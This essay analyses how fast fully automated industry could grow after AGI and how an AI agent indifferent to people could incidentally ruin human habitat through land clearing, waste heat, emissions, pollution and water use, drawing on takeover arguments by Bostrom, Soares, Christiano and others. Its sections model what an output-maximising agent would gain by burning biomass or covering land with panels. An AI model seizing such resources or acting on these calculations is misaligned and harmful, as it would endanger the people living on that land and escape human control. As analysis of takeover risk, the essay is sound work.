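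If this pattern continued, the doubling time would soon fall to zero, so something must stop it. Forethought suggests that living things give a rough idea of the limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that physics allows complex systems to copy themselves that fast. It doesn't show that steelworks can, because rats find their food ready-made, while industry has to make its inputs from ore. The costs of buildings, mines and power lines may also fall more slowly than the cost of robots, in which case they would limit how fast industry could double.

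### Objections to rapid growth

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years, during which AI might learn to do the remaining tasks.

This is a good reply if the remaining tasks are few and easy to learn. If people still had to do half of all tasks, production could only double before it ran short of workers. The remaining tasks might also take the longest to learn. A former accountant could not quickly start repairing chip-making equipment, for example. An AI that still needed people for such tasks would not yet be self-sufficient.

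Another common objection is that firms may be slow to adopt robots, just as they took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors. Binder thinks this would delay rapid growth without preventing it, and that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a long-term forecast, but a few extra years could matter a great deal to anyone trying to pass a law or build a safeguard before the factories multiply.

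Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder doubts a ban would last, because any country that allowed the expansion would soon become much richer and better armed than its neighbours, and he concludes that "someone would say yes". In his example, two countries start out equal and can each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

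His case is strongest against rules that only make building more expensive. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes his result as holding even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for safety and planning rules like those already in force, since the American data he used include their costs. His case is weaker against a ban, because steelworks and power stations are easy to see from a satellite, and a country that built them in defiance of an international agreement would probably need chips or machine tools from countries that had signed it. An agreement might still fail, but input-output tables can't be used to predict whether it would.

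According to Binder, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, and one Nobel laureate put the total gain at about 1 percent of US GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate roughly assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. AI has clearly improved since then, but the rapid growth he describes also requires machines that can do nearly all physical work. He acknowledges that the economists may be right that full automation won't happen, but his claim is about what would follow if it did.

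The two sides also measure different things. GDP adds up goods at market prices, while Binder counts physical output. If factories made a hundred times as many machines and each sold for a hundredth of the old price, the machines' total market value would not change. An economist could therefore be right that GDP will grow slowly even as mines, factories and power stations spread across the landscape, and this physical spread is what matters to the people living there.

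### What an agent would do with the capacity

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same distinction applies to AI takeover. A growth rate of 0.59 a year is how fast automated factories could expand if someone chose to reinvest everything. We can't infer from it whether an AI would make that choice, or whether an AI rather than people would own the factories.

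A doubling time of a little over a year further weakens Bostrom's concession about agents that can't convert matter easily. An agent relying on fully automated industry would be one of these, but almost any agent that can wait a few years would find the investment worthwhile. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, a region with good ore and a source of energy would offer a "cheap lunch" over a time step of a few years.

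*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites the turnpike theorem, a result in economics that resembles instrumental convergence. The theorem holds that a planner with a long enough horizon should bring the economy to its fastest growth rate and keep it there for most of the plan. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible and one who wanted as much electricity as possible would both start by building steelworks and machine shops, and would need to switch to their own products only near the end.

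A small calculation shows how near. Suppose an agent wants to make as many shoes as it can in T years, and its factories can either expand at rate g or make shoes. If it expands for t years and then makes shoes for the rest, the total is proportional to

e^(g × t) × (T − t).

The agent makes the most shoes in total if it switches from building factories to making shoes 1/g years before the end, where g is the annual growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.59, that is about 1.7 years. With ten years available, it should spend the first 8.3 years only building factories. It will end up with about 23 times as many shoes as if it had made shoes from the start. With only eighteen months, it should start making shoes immediately.

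To have a reason to cover a lot of land with factories, an AI needs a goal that more output would keep serving, several years to pursue it, and control of the investment. It doesn't need nanotechnology or an exotic goal. An AI that wanted 32 pairs of shoes would have little use for a second factory, and if it also cared about the people living near the site, it might not build even one. An AI that kept expanding would soon need much more electricity, and fields, forests and towns already cover much of the land where it could generate it.

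## Energy: what a square metre of living land is worth

Smelting ore, moving a robot's arm and switching transistors all take energy in a form that can do work, and most of it ends up as lukewarm heat with little further use. Better engineering can reduce the amount needed, but the supply still has to continue. Because this follows from physics, an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to want energy, with or without nanotechnology.

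Electricity is the most versatile form of energy. A good motor converts more than 90 percent of it into motion, a heater turns nearly all of it into heat, and processors run only on electricity. It can also split water to make hydrogen for steel and fertiliser. Unlike money, which is useful only while other people accept it, a power station would keep an AI's machines running even if every seller, court and central bank disappeared, as long as something could maintain it.

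### AI's present demand

Energy already limits computing. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 percent of world demand. It projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 percent in 2025.

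This happened even though the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. People use AI more, and increasingly for video, long chains of reasoning and work by agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. The IEA thinks faster growth before 2030 has become less likely because developers are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and chips. Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations, but supplying a data centre reliably this way requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the centre uses.

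People decided to build the data centres and are paying for them, so none of this is evidence about what AI systems want. But an AI that did want more computing power would face the same queue for turbines. Besides electricity, it would need high-bandwidth memory, which the industry expects to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

### Losses on the way

Turning electricity into heat is easy, but turning heat into electricity is wasteful. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_H and gives it off at T_C can convert at most

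1 − T_C/T_H

of it into work, counting both temperatures from absolute zero. For steam at 850 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the limit is 65 percent. Real power stations do worse. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, use efficiencies of 47 percent for modern gas plants, 34 percent for coal and 24 percent for wood chips.

Solar panels and wind turbines don't need a heat engine, but they deliver power only when the weather allows. The University of Michigan (2026) notes that solar output and electricity demand peak at different times, so a grid that relies on panels needs storage or customers who can delay their use. A battery typically returns 85 to 90 percent of the energy put into it, and long power lines lose a few percent more. Still, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), solar and wind are now the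 cheapest ways to generate electricity, even with enough batteries to provide power around the clock.

### The energy it takes to get energy

Somebody also has to spend energy building the power station. Energy payback time is how long a plant must run to produce as much energy as went into it. Energy return on investment, R, is the energy a plant delivers over its life divided by the energy that people spent to build, fuel and run it. The share left over for other uses is

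1 − 1/R.

A plant with an energy return of 2 leaves half its output for other purposes, a return of 10 leaves 90 percent, and a return of 50 leaves 98 percent, so raising the return above about 10 adds little.

Solar panels have improved a great deal. *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, estimates that European-made systems take 0.9 to 1.1 years to generate as much energy as was used to produce them, depending on where in Europe they stand. A system in Sicily that lasted twenty years would generate about twenty times the energy used to produce it. For large American solar farms, NREL's *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) gives a range of 0.5 to 1.2 years and a benchmark of 0.6. One reason for the improvement is that manufacturers now use about 2 grams of silicon per watt, compared with 16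 in 2004.

Wind turbines have similar energy payback times. Vestas, a manufacturer, reports 5 to 8 months for three onshore models in *Energy Payback & Return on Energy*. Evwind's *Life cycle analysis of a wind turbine* reports 13 months for Vestas' 15-megawatt turbine, and a return of 27 times the energy used over its life cycle.

Nuclear power has the highest energy return. The World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment* calculates a return of 59 over forty years and 70 over sixty. The association represents the industry, but the Swedish power company Vattenfall reported returns of 50 and 56 for two of its plants. In about six weeks at full power, a reactor produces as much energy as it took to set up, but building it takes four or five years.

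The solar and nuclear returns aren't directly comparable. Fraunhofer ISE counts each joule of electricity as nearly three joules of fuel, roughly what the grid would burn to produce it, while the World Nuclear Association counts it as one. By the Association's method, solar's return falls from 20 to about 7. Panels from a factory that ran entirely on solar electricity would have a return somewhere between 7 and 20, because panel factories now use both electricity and fuel. Even with a return of 7, panels would leave 86 percent of their output for other uses.

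An AI could therefore use panels to power the manufacture of more panels. If making panels took only energy, a payback time of one year would let the stock grow at a rate of nearly 1 a year. Binder estimated a rate of only 0.45 a year for a whole economy running on solar power and batteries, before accounting for construction delays. The need for factories, mines and machines limits growth more than the energy needed to make the panels does.

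### Two numbers from a paper about nanorobots

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that the living world is an attractive source of energy for an AI. By their figures, each square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10^8 joules in living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. Soares later repeated this tenfold ratio from memory as a reason for an AI to burn the biosphere.

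Both numbers come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which examines how fast self-copying nanorobots could eat every living thing on Earth. Freitas calculated the energy in biomass by multiplying about 10 kilograms of biomass per square metre of land by 10^7 joules per kilogram. For sunlight, he assumed eight hours of visible light at the intensity of a cloudless noon.

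These robots would consist largely of carbon, and biomass would be unusually valuable to them because almost no other natural material supplies both carbon and power. But Freitas assumes that their chemical work would take about 100 million joules per kilogram, ten times what a kilogram of biomass provides, and he doubts that they could convert all of the biosphere's carbon using chemical energy alone.

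Ordinary industry has much less use for a meadow. By weight, a typical solar panel is about 68 percent glass and 13 percent aluminium, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Most of the rest is plastic, which could be made from plants. But plants contain very little metal or glass-making material, so a panel factory would otherwise use them mainly as fuel.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies and estimates that life on land contains about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, or 3.2 kilograms per square metre of land. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases roughly 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns, which gives 1.1 × 10^8 joules per square metre.

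For sunlight, Fraunhofer ISE uses a reference value of 1,700 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, or 1.7 × 10^7 joules a day. Murphy and colleagues give a range from about 1,000 kilowatt-hours in Germany to over 2,300 in Chile. The living matter on an average square metre therefore contains about as much energy as a week of sunlight at the reference site. The agent could burn that matter only once, while sunlight arrives every day, so the comparison is a weaker reason to burn it than it may seem.

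### Burning the plants or collecting the sunlight

An agent that wants electricity would compare what it could generate from each. If B is the energy in the living matter on a square metre, S the daily sunlight, and e_B and e_S the efficiencies of the power station and the panels, then burning the living matter is worth

(B × e_B) / (S × e_S)

days of output from a square metre of panels. The table works this out with round numbers and again with current ones.

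| Per square metre | Round numbers | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight per day | 10^7 J | 1.7 × 10^7 J |
| Energy in living matter | 10^8 J | 1.1 × 10^8 J |
| Electricity from panels per day | 2 × 10^6 J (20% efficient) | 3 × 10^6 J (22.7% efficient, less a fifth for losses in the system) |
| Electricity from burning the living matter, once | 3–4 × 10^7 J (30–40% efficient) | 2.7 × 10^7 J (24% efficient) |
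| Days for panels to match it | 15–20 | about 9 |

The panel efficiency of 22.7 percent is Fraunhofer ISE's average for silicon panels shipped in 2024. The best commercial panels now reach almost 25 percent.

Nine days is an average, and some sites would be worth more as fuel. Installers leave gaps between rows of panels to prevent shading, and if panels covered only half the ground, the figure would double to 18 days. It would be 15 days with German sunlight, and about six weeks for a forest with five times the average biomass. A dense northern forest where panels could cover only half the ground would be worth about five months. But digging up roots is hard work. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 320 billion tonnes of carbon are above ground, so an agent that left the roots would get the equivalent of only six days from an average site.

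None of these adjustments changes the result much over a panel's life. In twenty years, a square metre of solar panels would generate about 800 times as much electricity as burning the biomass they replaced.

Letting the plants grow back and burning them again would still yield far less electricity than solar panels. Freitas cites average plant growth on land of 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre a year. Burning a year's growth, roots included, would generate less than 4 million joules of electricity, while panels on the same spot would generate about 1.1 billion, or 300 times as much. The gap is smaller on good farmland, but the University of Michigan reports that solar panels still need only 3.2 percent as much land as maize grown for ethanol to produce the same amount of energy.

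Data centres use 485 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Ignoring storage losses, solar panels covering about 1,570 square kilometres of sunny land, roughly the area of Greater London, could supply that. Generating as much by burning living matter would require stripping an area about the size of Latvia every year.

### Is the fuel still worth taking?

An agent could burn the plants first and then put up solar panels, just as it could take energy both on Earth and in space. Burning the plants would be worthwhile as long as they yielded more energy than it took to harvest and burn them.

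Biomass often yields more energy than it takes to collect and process. Murphy and colleagues give locally sourced wood chips an energy return of 32 as fuel, which means that harvesting, chipping and transport use about 3 percent of the energy in the wood. Wood pellets, which take more processing, return at most 1.6. An agent with a power station next to a forest would gain energy by burning the trees, and by the rule for when conversion is worthwhile, it would do so unless it had a better use for its machines.

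Burning everything that lives on land would generate enough electricity to meet present world demand for about 40 years. But it would be hard to power an industrial explosion this way before the panels are ready. The first year's supply alone would take some 23 billion tonnes of dry plant matter, more than twice the weight of coal the world now mines in a year, and most of the machinery to harvest and burn it doesn't exist. If electricity use grew at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, the whole stock would last less than six years.

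An agent that wanted fuel quickly would do better to start with coal. Freitas estimates that coal deposits, including undiscovered ones, contain 1 to 2 × 10^16 kilograms of carbon, which is 18 to 36 times as much as Bar-On and colleagues find in all living things. Much of that coal is probably too deep or too thinly spread to mine profitably, but the best of it lies in thick seams, needs no drying, and already has railways and power stations. An agent with limited equipment would use this better fuel first and leave the trees until it had machines to spare.

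Human bodies do even worse by this test. They contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, out of 550 billion tonnes in all living things, and burning all of them would meet the world's demand for electricity for less than a week. Coal contains more than 100,000 times as much carbon as human bodies do, so an agent that wanted carbon or fuel would have very little reason to get it from people.

Biomass could matter more to an agent in a hurry. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an agent that cared only about the next six months would get more energy from burning a forest than from building panels. An agent with a longer horizon might burn the forest to make panels sooner, but making one square metre of panels would take the energy from burning the living matter on about 40 square metres of land. Those panels would then generate that much energy every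 year.

### The site and its sunlight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares are therefore right that an indifferent agent could gain from using the energy in the biosphere, but most of the gain would come from sunlight. About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, according to the University of Michigan, compared with an average global electricity demand of 3.1 terawatts. An agent could collect only part of this, since much of it never reaches the surface and most of the rest falls on the sea. But the supply renews every day, and collecting it requires only the kind of panels that factories already make by the million.

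This changes which places an agent would want, because fuel is most plentiful in forests while sunlight is strongest in deserts, where there is little to clear and few people live. But sunlight varies much less from place to place than biomass does. The best sites in Chile get a little over twice as much sunlight as Germany, so an agent that had filled the deserts would still find farmland and forest well worth covering.

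The AI would then have to clear the plants to make room for the panels. Anyone who had depended on the land would be about as badly off whether the AI burned the plants for nine days' worth of electricity or left them to rot.

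## How industrial growth could ruin human habitat unintentionally

Incidental destruction is unintended harm to human habitat caused by using land, energy or materials for something else. This already happens when a new reservoir floods a village because the valley was a good place to store water. An AI could likewise clear a valley for solar panels without wanting anything from the people living there or wanting them gone.

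Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take far more damage than ruining one valley. Growing industry could do that much damage by covering the land, heating the Earth, changing the air or using up fresh water, each of which takes a different amount of growth. Any estimate of how soon this could happen assumes that industry keeps growing on Earth, at something like Binder's rates for a fully automated economy, and that nobody is both able and willing to stop it. If either assumption is wrong, the dates are wrong too, but the levels at which people get hurt stay the same.

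### Land

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, counting all fuels as well as electricity. Suppose solar panels supplied all of it, and each square metre of panel averaged 40 watts over the year, nights included. (Current panels at a sunny site average about 35.) The panels would cover half a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain and 0.3 percent of the world's land.

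People who study solar power seldom worry about running out of land. McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient* (2026) describes two studies, one of which mapped nearly 69,000 installations in 65 countries. Sarah Marie Jordaan, whose laboratory produced the studies, concluded that even rapid solar growth to reach net-zero emissions would need a negligible amount of land globally, though individual projects can do substantial local harm.

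That conclusion applies to an economy of roughly the present size. Producing a hundred times as much energy would require solar panels on 50 million square kilometres, a third of all land. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about ten years at Binder's continuous growth rate of 0.45 a year for an economy that runs on solar power and batteries. Construction delays might extend that to thirteen years.

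The gaps between rows of panels take up land too. At American solar plants, panels typically cover 40 to 50 percent of the ground if fixed in place and 25 to 40 percent if they turn to follow the sun (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022, *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*).

Existing solar farms generate even less from their land than those gaps would suggest. *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (TransitionZero, 2026) reports that satellite images show farms with a total capacity of 1,331 gigawatts, which had spread over another 2,355 square kilometres in three months. TransitionZero reported growth of 1,660 square kilometres, or 5.6 percent, in the previous quarter, so the total must now be about 34,000 square kilometres, or 0.02 percent of land. However, capacity measures output in full sun. The broadcaster DW puts the world's solar capacity at about 2,885 gigawatts in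 2025 and its share of electricity at about 10 percent, which implies that panels average only about a ninth of their capacity. At that rate, existing farms average roughly 5 watts per square metre of site.

| Average power per square metre of site | Land needed for 20 terawatts | Growth in energy use before sites cover a third of land | Years at 0.45 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 watts (panels edge to edge) | 0.3% | 100 times | 10 |
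| 20 watts (panels on half the ground) | 0.7% | 50 times | 9 |
| 5 watts (roughly the present average) | 2.7% | 12 times | 6 |

The land figures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of eight, but this moves the date by less than five years. Other corrections matter just as little. An economy that ran entirely on electricity would need less than 20 terawatts to do the same work, because engines and power stations waste more than half of the energy in their fuel. If it needed half as much, industry would fill the same land one doubling later, which is about a year and a half.

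The starting point matters more, because these years begin when solar power already supplies as much energy as the whole world uses today, about 20 terawatts. It now supplies about a third of a terawatt. Solar capacity almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, according to DW, and at that pace reaching 20 terawatts would take another sixteen years. An automated economy could get there sooner by putting much of its capacity into making panels, as American factories did with tanks.

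A third of the land is also a somewhat arbitrary threshold, because people depend on some land much more than on the rest. Crops grow on only about a tenth of all land, so an agent that built on every desert first could expand a great deal before it reduced food production. Solar panels covering half of the Sahara alone could supply about nine times the world's present energy use. But at a growth rate of 0.45 a year, energy use would increase ninefold in less than five years. An agent trying to expand quickly might also not start in the desert, since farmland is flat and already has roads and power lines.

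People could grow crops in the gaps between rows of solar panels. *A mosaic of microclimates*, a review of wildlife and plant life in large solar farms, includes a Chinese desert site where the light available to plants fell by 87 percent beneath the panels. On farmland with tracking panels, the loss ranged from 9 to 89 percent, so some crops would grow if the operator left room for them and let farmers in. An operator that needed more power could close the gaps and accept some shading between the panels.

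Panels could also float on the sea. An agent that could use the Earth's whole surface would have 3.4 times as much room as on land alone, and it would fill the extra area in under three more years. Waves and salt would make this expensive. Covering much of the sea would also shade the plankton that fish live on.

Long before this, an agent might run short of good sites and switch to nuclear power, which needs far less land for the same output. This would spare farmland for a while, but the reactors would add heat to the environment.

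### Waste heat

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so if industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

Waste heat currently has a tiny effect. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that the energy people used in 2022 averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, and no filter can remove it.

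Comparing energy use with the sunlight the Earth absorbs shows how much growth would matter. Above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts reach each square metre facing the sun. Averaged over the Earth's whole surface, this is 340 watts per square metre, because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the sun. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of that back into space and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts for the whole planet. Adding 10 percent to this would take 1.2 × 10^16 watts, which is 600 times present energy use and about nine doublings away.

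The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds a fraction q to the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun, the temperature T, counted from absolute zero, rises by

T × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1).

With q at 0.1, T rises by 2.4 percent. That is about 7 degrees Celsius if T is the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, as in Balbi and Lingam's model, or about 6 degrees if T is 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth appears to radiate when seen from space.

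Feedbacks would add to this warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. For carbon dioxide, climate scientists usually estimate that feedbacks more than double the warming. If they did the same here, 10 percent extra heat would eventually cause 15 degrees or more of warming, and 6 degrees would take only about 200 times present energy use. Some evidence suggests that the simple formula underestimates warming. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, Balbi and Lingam get 0.36 degrees of warming from waste heat, while a full climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54.

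Balbi and Lingam cite one set of ecological models in which a rapid rise of 6 degrees is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species depend on one another. They cite other work suggesting that a rise of more than 10 degrees would cause heat stress in many species, and that 12 would make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. So 6 degrees would probably not kill everyone directly, since people in cool places could survive the heat, but farming might fail after the loss of so many other species.

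At 2 percent growth a year, close to the long-run average, energy use would take 320 years to reach 600 times its present level. At 0.50 a year, Binder's rate for an economy running on nuclear power, it would take thirteen years, not counting construction delays. The sea would slow the warming only a little. If all the extra heat went into the top 100 metres of the ocean, that layer would initially warm by about two and a half degrees a year.

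*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) extends the same reasoning to the point where the surface reaches 100 °C. It calculates that this would happen in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where fusion plants multiply until the oceans boil. Boiling would require between 10,000 and 20,000 times present energy use, only four or five doublings beyond the 10 percent mark, but people would be dead well before then.

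Nachtrieb and Smith assume their growth rates, and one of the two works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space. They list several things that might slow AI's growth first: electricity could become too expensive, chips could become more efficient, developers could run out of human text to train on, and companies could spend less on training large models and more on running them. These are good reasons to doubt that AI's electricity use will grow by 15 percent a year for decades. They apply less to an agent that wants more factories for what the factories produce, because it would have uses for power besides training models.

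Fuel is a harder limit. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, known uranium resources could supply all the world's present energy use for about nine years in ordinary reactors. At a growth rate of 0.50, an economy that relied on these reactors would run out of uranium in less than three and a half years, when it was using only about five times as much energy as today. Breeder reactors, which Russia already operates, get dozens of times as much energy from the same uranium. Even they might need additional sources, such as thorium or uranium from seawater, to reach 600 times the present level of energy use. Fusion would remove the limit, because the oceans contain an enormous amount of deuterium, but nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Heating the planet this way would therefore require more than today's nuclear industry, though not molecular nanotechnology.

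Ten degrees of warming could be a disaster for people but would do little to stop industrial machines. For example, if a power station's cooling water warmed from 300 to 310 kelvin, its maximum possible efficiency with steam at 850 kelvin would fall only from 65 to 64 percent.

An agent that wanted to stay cool could reflect more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and building sunshades in space. The agent could also move its energy-intensive work off the planet. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) notes that direct heating might push a civilisation to spread out in this way, whatever its source of energy. SpaceX has already applied to American regulators to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Moving computers into orbit would help because they would radiate their heat straight into space, while power beamed back to Earth would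 still warm the planet when used.

### Why solar power heats the Earth less

Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Sunlight absorbed by a field becomes heat in the field. If a panel there turns some of the sunlight into electricity, that part becomes heat in a factory instead. The panel warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers and so absorbs light that would have been reflected back into space.

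On most land, solar farms reflect only slightly less sunlight than their surroundings. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms on albedo* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data on 116 large solar farms and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points. If panels cover half the ground and turn 18 percent of the light into electricity, such a farm adds about 0.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear power station adds about 3 units, two at the plant and one where the electricity is used. Power beamed from a satellite adds a little over 1, since none of that energy would otherwise have reached the Earth.

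Deserts are an exception because they are bright, so darkening them has a larger effect. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* reports that a solar field in a dry region reflected 17 percent of sunlight, while the bare desert reflected 38 percent. By the same calculation, that field adds more than 2 units of heat for each unit of electricity, which is not much better than a reactor. Air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Filling the deserts first would spare farmland but warm the climate more than building on darker land.

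Solar panels at sea would add very little heat because water is already almost as dark as the panels. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant* found that panels over a fish pond reflected 8.2 percent of sunlight, compared with 10.1 percent for open water.

The amount of warming depends heavily on the energy source. Solar farms with average reflectivity could generate 2,000 terawatts from two thirds of the world's land and warm the planet by about 0.2 degrees before feedbacks. Nuclear plants with the same output would warm it by about 3.5 degrees. However, the solar farms would leave people very little land to live on.

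### Greenhouse gases

An economy that grew on coal and gas would change the climate through carbon dioxide emissions long before its waste heat mattered. People have emitted roughly 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution and now emit about 40 billion a year. If emissions grew at 0.59 a year, Binder's rate for an automated economy with realistic delays, the next six years would add as much as all emissions to date. The two years after that would add more than twice that amount.

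In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn the living world for fuel, or enclose the sun and let the Earth freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he found it more plausible that rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate. An AI that developed as fast as possible, he wrote, would "wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people". But he didn't think this was the most likely way for people to die after an AI takeover. He was more worried about wars between AI systems, and about weak AI systems that might kill people in order to win.

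A fuel shortage might not stop this in time. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, coal resources could supply all the world's present energy use for about 900 years. Even if an agent could mine only a tenth of that coal, energy use could grow about fiftyfold at 0.59 a year before the coal ran out. Price is more likely to limit the damage. Solar power is already cheaper than coal in many places, so an agent that cared only about output would probably switch most of its electricity to solar for that reason alone. The danger is greatest if the agent can expand existing mines and power stations sooner than it can get panels.

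Switching to solar power would not end the emissions. Making cement involves heating limestone, which releases carbon dioxide whatever the heat source. This reaction alone releases about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. An economy that poured a hundred times as much concrete would release 150 billion tonnes a year, nearly four times the world's present emissions from all sources. Clearing land for solar panels would add more. Based on Bar-On and colleagues' estimate of the carbon in living things, clearing a third of the world's land, assuming average plant cover, and letting the plants burn or rot would release as much carbon dioxide as about fourteen years of present emissions.

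Using other building materials or capturing carbon dioxide at the kiln could prevent these emissions. But capture takes equipment and energy, and an agent indifferent to a warmer planet would have little reason to use them this way.

### Pollution

The most common copper mineral contains about as much sulphur as copper by weight. Smelting it produces around two tonnes of sulphur dioxide for each tonne of copper. Most modern smelters capture the gas and turn it into sulphuric acid, partly because laws require it and partly to sell the acid. If nobody bought the acid or enforced the laws, the cheapest option would be to release the gas into the air.

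Similar choices come up throughout heavy industry. Ore with 0.5 percent copper leaves almost 200 tonnes of ground-up rock for each tonne of metal, and rain can wash acid and arsenic out of the heap for centuries. Much of this pollution can harm people in ways it can't harm machines, which don't breathe or take in lead from drinking water.

Some pollutants also harm machines. Acid gases corrode steel, dust ruins chips during manufacture, and soot on a solar panel reduces its output. An AI would therefore have reasons to keep some of the air clean to protect its equipment, but it would have no such reason to remove mercury from rivers or to clean up a town where it had no equipment.

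It is hard to say how much pollution would threaten everyone. Dirty air already contributes to millions of deaths a year, but that number can't simply be scaled up, because pollution usually shortens lives and is worst near its source. People far from any factory would be affected last. Pollution seems more likely to depopulate particular regions than to kill everyone, unless industry spreads nearly everywhere or releases a long-lasting pollutant that spreads worldwide.

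### Fresh water

Industry can cool itself by evaporating water, but removing one terawatt of heat this way for a year takes about 13 cubic kilometres of it. If the economy used ten times as much energy as today and removed all the resulting heat by evaporating fresh water, it would evaporate about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, nearly as much as the world's farms now withdraw for irrigation and livestock. At a hundred times today's energy use, it would evaporate about 26,000 cubic kilometres a year, roughly two thirds of the combined flow of Earth's rivers.

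The tenfold increase takes about five years at 0.45 a year, so fresh water could run short before land does. These are upper limits, because plenty of industry doesn't evaporate water. Cars lose their heat to the air, and many coastal power stations use seawater for cooling. But the harm would begin well below these limits, because water shortages are local. A chip factory or a cluster of data centres could dry out one river basin while the next had plenty of water.

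Fresh water is also the easiest of these resources to replace. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and evaporating it removes nearly 700 kilowatt-hours of heat. An agent on the coast could therefore make its own cooling water using about half a percent as much energy as the water removes. Inland, it would need pipelines or large fans for air cooling, which take longer to build than a pump in the nearest river. A water shortage would therefore not limit industry for long, and people could have enough water too if somebody were willing to build desalination plants for them.

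### What people did to other species

People have already displaced much of the animal world without advanced technology. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock make up 95 percent of the mass of all mammals. He suggests that a superintelligence seeking materials and energy could marginalise people in the same way. Rollo writes for an organisation that campaigns against economic growth, but the figure is close to other estimates.

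That figure is slightly misleading, because there are now so many cattle and pigs that wild mammals would be a small share even if none had ever died out. Bar-On and colleagues offer a more direct measure, estimating that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before humans began wiping out the largest ones.

Hunters and whalers killed animals deliberately because they wanted the animals themselves, so they resemble an AI that wants people's atoms. Farmers are a closer parallel to an AI that ruins human habitat unintentionally. They had no use for the woodpeckers in a forest, but they wanted the land to grow wheat and graze sheep. They cut the forests down, and the animals there had nowhere to go. Farmers did this with axes and ploughs, which is good evidence that an agent can do enormous harm with very limited control over matter.

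The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen to people. Many species that died out lived on one island or ate one kind of food. Humans live almost everywhere and eat nearly anything. They can also move, build greenhouses, store grain, and bargain with or fight whoever is taking their land. The animals that do best around people, such as rats and pigeons, are adaptable too.

Machines would also need different land from farmers. Farmers compete with wild animals for fertile soil because both need food. An AI might have no use for a wet, green hillside where people could live, but it would need a great many sites with sunlight, ore or power lines if it kept growing.

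In other ways, people would be worse off than the animals displaced by human expansion. That expansion took thousands of years, which gave some species time to adapt and people time to set up reserves. Industry that doubled every year or two would leave much less time. People also rely on long supply chains. A wolf can still hunt after losing half its forest, but a city without power soon loses its water and food as well.

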